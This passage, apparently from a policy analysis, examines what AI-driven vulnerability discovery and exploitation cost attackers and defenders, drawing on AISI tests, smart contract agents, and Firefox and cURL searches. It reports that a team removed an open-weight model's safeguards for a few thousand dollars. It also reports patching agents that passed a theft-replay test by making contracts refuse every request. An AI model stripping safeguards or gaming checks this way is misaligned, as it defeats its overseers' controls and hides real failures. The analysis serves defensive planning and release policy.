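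AISI also runs a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports that AISI's best run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, took around ten hours and completed 22 steps. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) quotes prices that AISI published in July 2026 for runs of 100 million tokens: about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models. None of these models finished the test.

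Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, AISI reported in April. AISI hasn't published what those attempts cost. The writer Drew Breunig estimated $12,500 each by pricing all 100 million tokens at the model's output rate of $125 per million. Crosley points out that this is far too high because most of the tokens in a long run are input. He notes that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which would put a run at a few hundred dollars. If a run costs $425, three successes in ten attempts come to about $1,400 per success, compared with about $42,000 using Breunig's estimate. The two estimates use the same experiment and price list, and differ only in how they count tokens.

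Harder tasks cost much more. According to The Decoder, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. At the Opus price of about 85 cents per million tokens, a billion tokens costs about $850. AISI also thinks performance on The Last Ones would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so an attacker's best budget may be larger than any AISI has tested.

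### What the prices leave out

Most of the items missing from the published figures would raise the estimated cost of an attack. One is the cost of failed searches, which people are less likely to write about than successful ones. PentesterLab (2026) describes a failure in which an automated testing agent called Strix used almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens on some code and missed the flaw in it. An attacker has to cover the cost of such failures from the proceeds of successful searches.

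Human work is another cost. Heelan chose the code, described how it worked and told o3 to look for one particular type of memory error. He then had to read the output, which he estimates contained about one real flaw for every 50 false reports. At an illustrative 15 minutes per report and $100 an hour, checking 50 reports would cost $1,250, more than ten times the price of the runs. The $116 spent on runs could therefore greatly understate the cost of finding a flaw.

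Checking is much cheaper when a computer can do it. A program can run an exploit on a forked blockchain to test whether it makes money. For memory errors, Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects crashes, and all 112 flaws they had earlier reported to Firefox using Opus 4.6 turned out to be real. The tool doesn't work for logic errors, such as a login page that somebody can bypass, because they don't crash the program. Human checking therefore adds little to the cost of attacking a smart contract but may add a lot for a web application. Defenders have to check reports too, then write and install a fix.

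Someone also has to build the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls what it looks at next. In PentesterLab's example, a small model running on a local computer found the flaw every time because its harness had it review the code file by file, which used 120 million tokens. Most of the other models also found the flaw once they reached the right file. Building a harness raises the cost of the first attack, but the attacker can reuse it on thousands of targets at almost no extra cost.

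After building an exploit, the attacker still has to turn it into money. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes between a defect, one component of an exploit, a complete chain of exploits and access to a victim's system, each with its own price. Ellis adds that an exploit is worth less if it is hard to maintain or likely to be detected. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, and they need a permission that most well-protected machines disable. In The Last Ones, the attacker also starts inside the network, which nobody defends. In the smart contract search, each agent began with a million coins that a real thief would have to own or borrow, and the $109 margin doesn't include the cost of laundering the stolen funds.

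A criminal may also have to remove a model's safeguards. Crosley quotes an Anthropic report from September 2026 in which a team inexperienced at the task did this to GLM-5.3, another Chinese model with open weights, for about $4,400 in computing time. The report estimates that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. This is a one-time expense, and criminals can avoid it by downloading one of the versions without safeguards that other developers published within days of the model's release.

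Other omissions make the estimates higher than the attacker's true cost. Xiao and colleagues call their costs a rough upper bound, because an attacker could use contracts' histories or patterns in their code to skip those unlikely to be worth searching. An attacker can also use one flaw more than once. In a theft called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one trading pool, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by going through all the pools that held the vulnerable token. In ordinary software, an exploit can work on every machine that hasn't installed the fix, so the attacker can spread the cost of finding it over many victims.

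List prices could overstate or understate the real cost. Opus 4.6 has a list price of $5 per million input tokens, but AISI's runs cost about 85 cents per million, presumably because providers charge much less for text the model has already processed in the same session. AISI also warns that it used developers' advertised prices for open models, and that the real computing costs may differ because it ran those models elsewhere. An attacker who owns the hardware pays mostly for electricity, as PentesterLab points out, but has to buy the hardware first.

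For the smart contract search, the added costs matter more than the savings. If each run had also needed the $3 that Gervais and Zhou allow for infrastructure, the search would have cost about $12,000 and lost about $8,300. Even without that expense, the $218 profit would cover only about two hours of work at $100 an hour. Xiao and colleagues showed that an agent can find and exploit new flaws at about the cost of running it, but that isn't strong evidence that a criminal would have made money from this group of contracts in October 2025.

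### How fast the cost is falling

Revenue shows the steepest trend in this research. Xiao and colleagues tested agents on thefts that took place after the models' training data ended, and found that the money an agent could take doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on 12 contracts with flaws that had become public since January. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months since then.

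The tests measure how much money an agent can take from contracts with known flaws, so they don't show that the cost of an attack halves every 0.7 months. A few large thefts dominate the total. In the first version, two of the 19 contracts that the agents exploited accounted for 92% of the money. A model that learns to exploit one more contract that holds a lot of money can double the total without becoming any cheaper to run. Mythos Preview also exploited every contract in the newer set, which leaves little room for improvement on that set.

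Xiao and colleagues' figures on token use come closer to showing a cost trend. Over four generations of Claude models, released within about six months, the median number of tokens for a successful exploit fell by about two thirds (they give both 70.2% and 65.8%). They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. This estimate applies to contracts with a flaw the agent can exploit. In the live search, nearly all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and that cost falls only if the agent also stops sooner or tokens get cheaper.

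A model with more expensive tokens can still produce cheaper exploits if it succeeds more often. In the Firefox experiment in which Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, Mythos Preview produced 181. If both models used the same total number of tokens, each Mythos Preview exploit would have cost about one eighteenth as much, even at five times the price per token. Both models attacked a version of the browser without some of its usual defences, so the gap could be different in practice. According to Crosley, Anthropic now charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

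The fastest fall in cost for a single flaw was reported by Xint, a company that sells automated security testing. *The falling cost of a hack* tested whether seven publicly available models could find a critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. Xint says the flaw wasn't in the models' training data. At first, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September, about eight months after the first attempt, another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

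The last two figures imply that the cost fell tenfold in two months, but they cover only one flaw, which the researchers knew was there. They also exclude the cost of searching code that has no flaws. Xint benefits if customers believe that attacks are becoming cheap. The series is good evidence that a flaw can go from out of reach to costing a few dollars to find within a year, but much weaker evidence of how fast costs fall in general.

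Other recent measurements also show low prices, although they cover different tasks and don't form a trend. AISI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering problem in just over ten minutes for $1.73, when an expert had taken about 12 hours. Exploit Intel describes a run on a V8 flaw that already had a fix, which cost $14.38 in total. More than half of that went on seven versions of the exploit code, six of which failed. AISI's July prices allow a fairer comparison because they come from the same test, The Last Ones, on which GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price.

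As model costs fall, human time makes up a larger share of the total cost. In the Anthropic report on GLM-5.3, a researcher used a smaller version of the model to turn the public details of a Chrome fix into a working chain of exploits. The model ran for eight hours, which cost $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes, which would cost $33 at $100 an hour.

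## How the value of the target changes the result

The second premise of the cost argument is that attacks follow once a working exploit costs less than the target yields. For a thief who only wants money, this is close to a definition of a worthwhile attack. The premise leaves open which targets become worthwhile as searching for exploits gets cheaper, how much money those targets hold, and how it applies to attackers who want something other than money.

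### Why attackers left small programs alone

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini and colleagues value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of the exploit. That cost is mostly fixed, because someone has to understand a program before they can find a flaw in it, and this takes about as long whether the program has a thousand users or a million.

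Suppose an attacker earns $1 per user. An exploit for a program with ten million users costs $1 million, and one for a program with 10,000 users costs $50,000. The attacker would make $9 million from the popular program and lose $40,000 on the obscure one. If a model cuts the cost of the obscure exploit to $1,000, the attacker makes $9,000 from it. The attacker would need to exploit 1,000 such programs to match the profit from the popular one, which is only realistic if each needs hardly any human work.

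The need for skilled labour also limited what attackers did after they broke in. They could spend months on one rich target, such as a bank, or write one generic attack for millions of victims. Ransomware is a generic attack. It encrypts every victim's files and demands a payment, because most people want their files back. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents remove the need to choose. An attacker whose agent can cheaply adapt to thousands of targets can fail on most of them and still make a profit.

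Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read their code for $270 and flagged 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. One extension fetched its settings from a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone who bought the domain could have sent code to the extension's users and changed what they saw on their bank's website.

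They thought such attacks were still too expensive, and noted that companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for this type of flaw. But the model cost only $90 per serious flaw ($270 for three), so its charges weren't the main obstacle. The model couldn't write the exploits, and people had to check all 54 reports by hand. At 15 minutes per report and $100 an hour, checking would add $1,350 and bring the cost to $540 per serious flaw. An attacker targeting an extension with 1,000 users would have to make 54 cents per user to cover that, before paying for an exploit.

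AI can also raise the profit per victim, which a break-even value leaves out because it treats the amount at stake as fixed. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as an ordinary search tool. The model's search cost $60 to $100 and the ordinary search $1.50, but Carlini and colleagues calculate that using the model pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Another model inferred from the emails that one employee was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. In a third test, a model operated a bank's website to send $500 to a chosen address, at a cost of about $3. This wasn't a complete attack, because the real bank would have asked the customer to confirm the payment, but it suggests that an attacker could tailor an attack to each victim for a few dollars.

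### Counting targets and counting money

When the break-even value falls, more targets become worth searching, but the number of targets is a poor measure of how much money is at risk. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 contracts, 900 hold $10,000 each, 90 hold $100,000 each and ten hold $5 million each. Those ten hold $50 million of the $68 million total.

| Fall in the attacker's break-even value | Newly exposed contracts | Newly exposed money |
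|---|---|---|
| $6 million to $600,000 | 10 (1%) | $50 million (74%) |
| $600,000 to $60,000 | 90 (9%) | $9 million (13%) |
| $60,000 to $6,000 | 900 (90%) | $9 million (13%) |

The last row covers the gap between Gervais and Zhou's two break-even values. A developer could truthfully report either that a fall of this size exposes 90% of all contracts, or that 87% of the money was already exposed or remains out of reach. In this example, all of that 87% was already exposed.

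Most contracts have no flaw, so an attacker can steal only some of the exposed money. Suppose a scan costs $3, 0.1% of contracts have a flaw, and the attacker reaches half of the flaws before a defender does. Searching the 900 small contracts then costs $2,700 and brings in $4,500 on average, while searching the ten large ones costs $30 and brings in $25,000. However, the owners of large contracts have probably paid for better testing. If large contracts have flaws a tenth as often, the attacker expects only $2,500 from them, and the small contracts account for more of the losses. To estimate harm, a developer would therefore need an incidence rate for each size of target. The search by Xiao and colleagues found only two flaws, which is too few to estimate those rates.

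The number of targets may also matter. Nine hundred robberies of $10,000 each could ruin more people than one robbery of $9 million from an investment fund. Whoever writes a release rule has to specify which of these it is meant to prevent.

### One theft and a $20,000 cap

The amounts in the A1 experiment are far more uneven than in the invented example. Uranium, a trading application, accounts for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million total, and the other 25 successes account for about $736,000. Applying Gervais and Zhou's $20,000 revenue cap to each theft separately reduces the total by more than 97%, to about $237,000.

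Whether an attack looks profitable depends on which average is used. The table uses o3-pro's success rate of 54.2%, a cost of $6.59 per scan and an incidence rate of 0.1%, for an attacker with no rival.

| Measure of what a success brings in | Amount | Expected revenue per scan | Profit per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 26 successes | $359,000 | $194 | $188 |
| Mean without Uranium | $29,400 | $15.95 | $9.36 |
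| Mean with a $20,000 cap | $9,100 | $4.95 | −$1.64 |
| Median | $6,300 | $3.42 | −$3.17 |

A developer that promised to restrict a model once searching with it became profitable would restrict o3-pro on the first two measures and release it on the other two, given the same experimental results. With a plain mean, the decision can depend on whether the test set includes one huge theft. A cap makes the result more stable, but a model that can take $8 million counts the same as one that can take $20,000. The median has a similar problem, since it would stay the same if every large theft were ten times larger.

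The value of the target also changes comparisons between models. o3-pro succeeded in 39 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18, so o3-pro was about twice as good by this count. But Gemini never exploited Uranium, and the contracts it did exploit yielded at most $291,000 in total. Measured in dollars, o3-pro looks about 30 times as dangerous. SCONE-bench also scores agents by the money they take, so one valuable target can distort its comparisons in the same way. Huang and colleagues score each case by the agent's profit as a share of the original thief's, so a small theft counts as much as a large one. This is a better measure of skill, but a developer couldn't use it alone to estimate losses.

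A1's revenue can greatly understate what an attacker could take, even before it is capped. The real Uranium thief took $40.8 million, nearly five times as much as A1. A thief took $8.57 million from SafeMoon, another contract in the test, while A1 took about $10,300. Gervais and Zhou designed the agent to prove that an exploit works and left maximizing revenue for later.

Losses outside cryptocurrency are also uneven. *RCVaR* (2023) uses industry reports to estimate what cyberattacks cost companies, and finds a long tail of a few companies with very high yearly costs. Those companies would pull up an average loss per company, so it would have much the same problem as the average theft in the A1 experiment.

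### Are attackers already searching small targets?

If the premise is right, thieves should now be stealing from contracts they used to ignore. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reports that thieves search almost anything, even for a few hundred dollars. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn told the outlet that AI has made it cheaper to search old and badly maintained contracts. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security firm, described identical attacks on many contracts at once.

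A few hundred dollars wouldn't cover the $1,738 that Xiao and colleagues paid per working exploit. Attackers could still profit if one exploit worked on many contracts that share the same code, which would fit Ajayi's account. But an ordinary script can also repeat an attack, so the pattern doesn't prove that anybody used AI. DL News' main example, however, is a large target. Truebit, whose code was over five years old, lost $26 million. Urrutia thinks AI probably helped, though nobody has confirmed it.

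According to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, the security firm PeckShield counted 16 hacks in January 2026, around 40 a month from April to June, and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's. We would expect this pattern if attackers were moving on to smaller targets. The August hacks still averaged $2.7 million, but a few large ones could have raised that average even if most were small. We would need to know how much was stolen in each hack to tell whether targets are getting smaller.

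zkSecurity's individual cases are more informative. Thieves twice drained Aztec Connect, a service its developers had already retired, for about $2.2 million each time. Another attacker took just 5 ether from a system that used advanced cryptography. Its developers hadn't finished a setup step, a mistake that zkSecurity says a very simple prompt can detect. Few people can analyse such systems by hand, so 5 ether would hardly have justified the effort before. zkSecurity sells AI-assisted audits and benefits if people worry about this, but the theft itself is a fact. So is the theft of about $1,000 from one of the two contracts in Xiao and colleagues' search. Thieves clearly do take small sums, and the evidence that AI is the reason is suggestive but incomplete.

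### The attacker's gain and the victim's loss

With a smart contract, the thief's gain is usually close to the owner's loss, because the same coins move from one to the other. This is rarely true of other targets. A hospital might pay a $200,000 ransom after an attack and also spend $5 million on rebuilding its systems and treating patients at other hospitals, while delayed treatment might harm some patients. The attacker compares the cost of the attack only with the $200,000. To the attacker, an online shop that would pay the same ransom is an equally good target, although an attack on it might do a hundredth of the damage.

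An attacker who shuts down a water utility's pumps but has no way to demand payment earns nothing, though the damage may be enormous. A break-even calculation would rank the utility below a smart contract holding $10,000 as a target.

A release rule would need to consider both the attacker's gain and the victim's loss. The gain helps predict whether a criminal will attack, and the loss determines how much the attack matters. A rule based only on the gain would protect the targets that are easiest to turn into money, which aren't necessarily the ones people most need to protect.

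### Attackers who don't need a profit

The utility is a likely target for people who want to cause damage, and they have no monetary break-even value. A researcher can still calculate a figure such as $6,000, but the target contains no sum of money to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues therefore model only criminals, adding that states already have the resources they need and that the AI models of 2025 were unlikely to help them much. That second claim is much less reliable today, because Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the Firefox experiment.

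Timing can matter more to these attackers than cost. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) gives the example of activists who attack a government site just before the approval of a controversial law, when the press is watching. Spies have to get a secret before it loses its value. For either group, a $50,000 exploit that works this week may be better than a $500 one that won't work until next month.

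*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a similar argument to systems that many financial firms share. An attacker who wants money has good reasons to prefer smaller targets, because a shared system is well defended and attacking it invites a police investigation or retaliation. A state preparing to disrupt another country's economy hardly cares about these obstacles, and the shared system is its best target. Strong defences and the threat of retaliation therefore prevent many ordinary attacks but not the worst ones. The paper also concludes that past attacks provide little evidence about a systemic attack, because most were by criminals, who had no reason to attempt one. This result comes from a theoretical model, but it fits the hospital and utility cases well.

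Costs still matter to a state with a limited budget, because it can attack more targets if each exploit is cheaper. But there is no dollar value at which such attacks begin, so a break-even threshold can't be used to predict them or rule them out.

### What buyers of exploits pay for

Exploit prices show how much governments value access to a device. Crowdfense buys exploits and sells them to governments. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, its 2024 price list offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. Someone who finds an exploitable flaw in one of these products can therefore make money from it even if the affected devices contain nothing to steal.

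Much of an exploit's price depends on the buyer's conditions. Crowdfense paid $10,000 to $9 million for complete chains of exploits or exclusive capabilities that nobody had reported, and proportionally less for partial chains, according to Security Affairs. Zerodium, another buyer, said its prices depended on factors including how reliably an exploit works, which versions it covers and which defences it gets past. Exodus Intelligence, a third, offered a possible quarterly bonus to sellers who kept quiet. An exploit becomes useless once the software maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, according to Fortune (2016). Crowdfense's director told Vice that many of the iPhone exploits on the market weren't "intelligence-grade".

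Subtracting an AI model's costs from these prices is therefore misleading. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on the attempts in which Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits, or about $2,000 each. The browser's usual defences would have stopped both, so exploits like these aren't worth millions to anybody.

The prices also depend on scarcity. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense's whole programme was worth $30 million. That would pay for only four iPhone exploits at the top price of $7 million. If AI made good exploits plentiful, sellers couldn't all expect that much. Vice reported that Zerodium had earlier lowered its price for one kind of iPhone exploit when more were on offer. Published price lists are also an imperfect guide. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero, which offered $20 million in 2023, told TechCrunch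 that its rivals were probably paying more than their public lists suggested.

### Cheaper ways in

An attacker who could afford an exploit may not need one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* lists several alternatives, such as buying stolen passwords, recruiting an insider, tricking an employee with a fake email or setting up a fake company. It also collects figures on how attackers got in:

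| Way in | Verizon's 2025 report, share of breaches | Mandiant's 2025 report, share of investigations with a known way in |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen or misused passwords | 22% | 16% |
| Fake emails and other phishing | 16% | 14% |

The two companies see different victims, which may explain why they disagree about how attackers most often break in. In both reports, exploits account for a large minority of break-ins. Many of these exploits used flaws that were already public, so an even smaller share of break-ins depended on finding new ones.

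The second premise should therefore compare the cost of an exploit with both the value of the target and the cost of the cheapest alternative. If a stolen password for a company's payroll system costs $200, a sensible thief will buy the password whether an exploit costs $5,000 or $500, and will switch to the exploit only if it costs less than $200. The smart contract studies don't cover this choice. Gervais and Zhou, for example, excluded attacks that require a private key or an administrator's permissions, although a thief who can steal a key doesn't need a flaw in the code.

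Figures from the security company VulnCheck, cited in the same paper, also count against a simple version of the premise. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws catalogued in 2025, but by the end of the year it had confirmed real attacks on only about 1% of all the flaws catalogued that year. Some of the exploits were AI-written code that may not work, and some attacks go unnoticed, especially those by spies. Even so, attackers seem to have ignored most of the flaws that already had a free public exploit.

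## What defenders pay, and who counts as the defender

According to the third premise, a defender must have more at stake than an attacker for a search with the same model to cover its costs. Gervais and Zhou's figure of $60,000 supports this for an outside researcher paid through bounties, which they assume are a tenth of what a thief could take. But outsiders find only some of the flaws that defenders fix. Of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April 2026, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the rest itself, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

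### Three defenders

A bounty hunter searches other people's software and is paid only for being the first to send in a valid report, which also earns some reputation. The hunter doesn't have to fix anything and loses only the cost of the search if an attacker finds the flaw first.

The owner of the asset is whoever loses money if an attack succeeds. An owner who removes a flaw in time avoids the whole loss. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang include repairs, legal costs, reputational damage and lost future sales in that loss. But the owner has to pay for the fix, and saves nothing if no attacker would ever have used the flaw.

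A maintainer looks after code that other people's products rely on, often without pay. If a maintainer spends an evening fixing a flaw that would have cost a bank $1 million, the bank saves the money and the maintainer loses the evening. That would not change if the bank had $100 million at stake, so the maintainer has no break-even value unless somebody who benefits from the fix pays for it.

### The owner's break-even value

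Gervais and Zhou don't give a formula for the owner. The one below is a new calculation that uses their numbers:

break-even value = [(c + t) / (ρS) + F] / q

where:

- c is the scan cost.
- t is the cost of checking the output, per scan.
- ρ is the incidence rate.
- S is the model's success rate on a flawed target.
- F is the cost of fixing one flaw.
- q is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw.

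Each scan costs c + t, and finding a flaw takes 1/(ρS) scans on average, so finding one costs an average of (c + t)/(ρS). Adding F gives the full cost of removing the flaw. Removal prevents a loss only with probability q, so it is worthwhile only if the possible loss is at least the full cost divided by q.

With c at $3, ρ at 0.1%, S and q at 1 and no other costs, the owner breaks even at $3,000. That is half of the $6,000 that Gervais and Zhou calculate for the attacker, so the asymmetry now favours the defender. The owner's break-even point is lower because it can search without a rival before the contract goes online, while the attacker in their model loses half of the races. If the owner waits until after launch and an attacker finds half of the flaws first, the owner's break-even point also rises to $6,000.

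Checking can easily reverse the result. At $97 per scan, the owner pays $100 for each of 1,000 scans and breaks even at $100,000.

| Change to the basic case | Owner breaks even at |
|---|---|
| None | $3,000 |
| Checking costs $3 per scan | $6,000 |
| Checking costs $97 per scan | $100,000 |
| The model finds half of the flaws | $6,000 |
| A fix costs $10,000 | $13,000 |
| An attacker would have used one flaw in ten | $30,000 |
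| Checking at $3, half of the flaws found, a $10,000 fix and one flaw in ten used | $220,000 |

Whether defenders are at a disadvantage depends on who is defending and which costs we count. Attackers bear some of these costs too. If an attacker also had to spend $97 on checking, its break-even value would be $200,000 and the owner would be ahead again. The comparison depends most on the costs that only a defender has to pay. An attacker never pays for a fix, for example. It can also ignore any report that looks doubtful, while an owner who does this may leave a real flaw open.

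The chance of an attack, q, is hard to estimate. It may be close to 1 for a smart contract with money in it, since within four days a thief had robbed one of the two contracts in Xiao and colleagues' search. For ordinary software it may be far lower. VulnCheck found that by the end of 2025 attackers had used about 1% of the flaws catalogued that year. Using 1% for q raises the basic $3,000 to $300,000, but this is a crude guide because those flaws were already public.

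Releasing a model can also change q, which makes the owner's break-even value a misleading measure of safety. Suppose a release raises q from 10% to 50%. The owner's break-even value falls from $30,000 to $6,000, so defence looks five times as worthwhile, but only because attacks are five times as likely. Under a rule that compared defenders' and attackers' break-even values, this would count as an improvement.

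The two sides' values also can't be compared directly unless the owner loses exactly what the attacker gains. If a company would lose $10 for every dollar the attacker takes, an owner's break-even value of $30,000 corresponds to only $3,000 of attacker profit. The hospital in the earlier ransom example would lose about $25 for every dollar the attacker takes. Owners with a lot to lose therefore have good reason to search for flaws that bounty hunters would ignore.

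### From a report to a fix

The terms t and F cover most of what a defender does. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro divide this work into five stages in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*:

1. Generating candidate reports, which includes the model's charges and the computers it runs on.
2. Validating the reports, which means reproducing each problem and removing duplicates.
3. Proving impact, for example by showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw.
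4. Preparing the fix, with tests and an explanation of what it changes.
5. Review by the maintainer, who also has to release the fix.

They calculate the cost per accepted finding by adding the costs of every stage except the third and dividing by the number of reports the maintainer accepts as real vulnerabilities. They count proof of impact separately because a maintainer can often accept a flaw without it. In the owner's formula, the first stage corresponds to c, the second to t, and the last two to F.

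Pesoli and colleagues' main example is the two-week search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 became accepted vulnerabilities. Neither company published the cost, so the paper uses a range of assumptions. If the model and its tools cost $5,000 to $20,000, finding each accepted vulnerability cost $227 to $909. If an expert spent between half an hour and two hours on each report at $100 to $250 an hour, validating the reports cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability.

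They don't put numbers on the later stages. The table does this with illustrative values, using $150 an hour throughout.

| Stage | Assumption | Total | Per accepted vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating reports | $10,000 for the whole search | $10,000 | $455 |
| Validation | One hour for each of 112 reports | $16,800 | $764 |
| Preparing the fix | Five hours for each of 22 vulnerabilities | $16,500 | $750 |
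| Review and release | Five hours for each of 22 vulnerabilities | $16,500 | $750 |
| All four | | $59,800 | $2,718 |

With these values, the cost per accepted finding would fall by 17%, to about $2,260, if the model were free. It would fall by 22%, to about $2,110, if the model's price stayed the same but 44 of the 112 reports were vulnerabilities. A low-priced model that produces many bad reports can therefore cost more to use than a higher-priced model that produces fewer.

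The example also suggests that $97 of checking per scan is too high for this kind of search. Most scans didn't lead to a report, so even the top of the validation range, $56,000, is only about $9 for each of the 6,000 files. That is still above the $3 at which the owner loses its advantage in the basic case.

Pesoli and colleagues count the other 90 reports as part of the cost of finding 22 vulnerabilities. But those reports described real bugs that Mozilla may have wanted to fix anyway. If so, some of the validation cost should be counted as ordinary maintenance.

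Some of the validation can be automated. R&D World describes an eight-stage system that Cloudflare, which runs networks for other companies' websites, built around Mythos Preview. About fifty agents search in parallel, each for one type of attack in one part of the code. Another agent, which uses a different model and can't report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding. A later stage checks whether an outsider could reach the flaw. This moves part of the cost from staff time to model charges, which are falling much faster.

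The defender can also save money by fixing flaws without first proving that they are exploitable. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check. If a tool detects one of a few dangerous kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes the error is exploitable and fixes it. An attacker needs a working exploit, and even the two crude Firefox exploits from Opus 4.6 cost about $2,000 each. Attackers on Firefox generally have to combine several flaws, so fixing one can make the others useless.

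### Firefox and cURL

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, including 271 that Mythos Preview had found for one release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 at its second-highest severity level, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One bug the AI search found had been in the browser for 20 years.

Mozilla had tried this earlier with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the models only read the code and made too many false reports. Its new system also writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and drops any it can't reproduce. Mozilla built the system on machinery it already used for fuzzing, then connected it to the systems it uses to sort reports and release fixes. This took a lot of adjustment, and the result wouldn't transfer directly to another project. But once the system was working, Mozilla could easily switch models,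 so it was ready when it got access to Mythos Preview.

More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla gives no costs, but if 100 engineers had each spent 160 hours at $100 an hour, the work would have cost $1.6 million, or about $3,800 for each of the 423 fixes. The true figure could be well below this, since few of them can have worked on nothing else, or well above it, since the effort began before April. Either way, fixing the flaws probably cost much more than finding them.

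The search also produced evidence about a cheaper defense than fixing flaws one at a time. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's protections by altering the templates that its internal objects share, so Mozilla changed the browser to prevent anyone from altering them. The logs from the AI search contain many attempts at this kind of attack, all of which failed. Mozilla paid for one change that protects against every flaw of this type, including those nobody has found.

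Daniel Stenberg's cURL project has far fewer people to deal with reports. According to Happe, Cito and Wachter's *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), about 15% of the reports it received used to describe a real vulnerability, but only 5% did in 2025. If each report takes an hour to check at $100 an hour, the cost of checking rises from $667 to $2,000 per vulnerability. The project tried new submission forms and ways to detect AI-written text, but they didn't help much, and it later gave up its bounty.

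Then the reports got better, and Stenberg was soon spending several hours a day on the good ones. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the start of this "high quality chaos", as he calls it, to about March. In May, his *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) announced that Anthropic's model had found only one vulnerability in curl. R&D World adds that the flaw was minor, that curl has 178,000 lines of code, and that earlier AI tools had found more. But the community kept looking, and a later release fixed 18 flaws, a record for the project at the time. One of them was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026).

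The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Neither the break-even formula nor the pipeline accounts for such a pause. If a project has no hours left for fixes, a flaw stays open however much money is at stake. In the autumn, however, the project brought a release forward to 14 October because one report described a serious flaw. That release was to fix 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

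In November, Anthropic scanned cURL at its own expense and sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Many reports included a suggested fix, but a person usually had to work out the right one. When Stenberg wrote the post, the project still hadn't dealt with 11 of the bugs.

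The defender paid nothing for this scan. At one hour per report and $100 an hour, checking the reports would still have cost $900 for each of the five vulnerabilities, before any fixes. Stenberg also points out that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, which suggests that q was low for many of them. He says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

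Anthropic's models searched both projects, so better AI doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Firefox is a much larger program with more to find, and Mozilla had paid staff and a working system for turning reports into fixes. cURL became Stenberg's full-time job after 23 years as a hobby, so he isn't strictly an unpaid maintainer. But the cURL project can't hire more people each time somebody builds a better model, and the companies that avoid losses because of its work don't automatically pay for it.

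Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies which rely on open-source code should pay for the search, the validation and a draft fix before they contact the maintainer. In the worked example, this would leave the maintainer to cover $750 of the $2,718 cost. The maintainer would still have to read the fix carefully, because attackers can hide new flaws in helpful-looking patches. Happe and colleagues cite research that puts the cost of such an attack at about a thousandth of the cost of defending against it.

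### Tests of attack and repair

If AI could also write the fixes, the defender's costs would fall further. Huang and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in CyberChainBench. A patch passed if a replay of the original theft failed or made less than 1% of the original profit, and if a set of past transactions by ordinary users worked as before. The researchers added the second condition because some agents had stopped the theft by making the contract refuse every request. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the thefts, but only 1.1% of its patches also kept the contract working.

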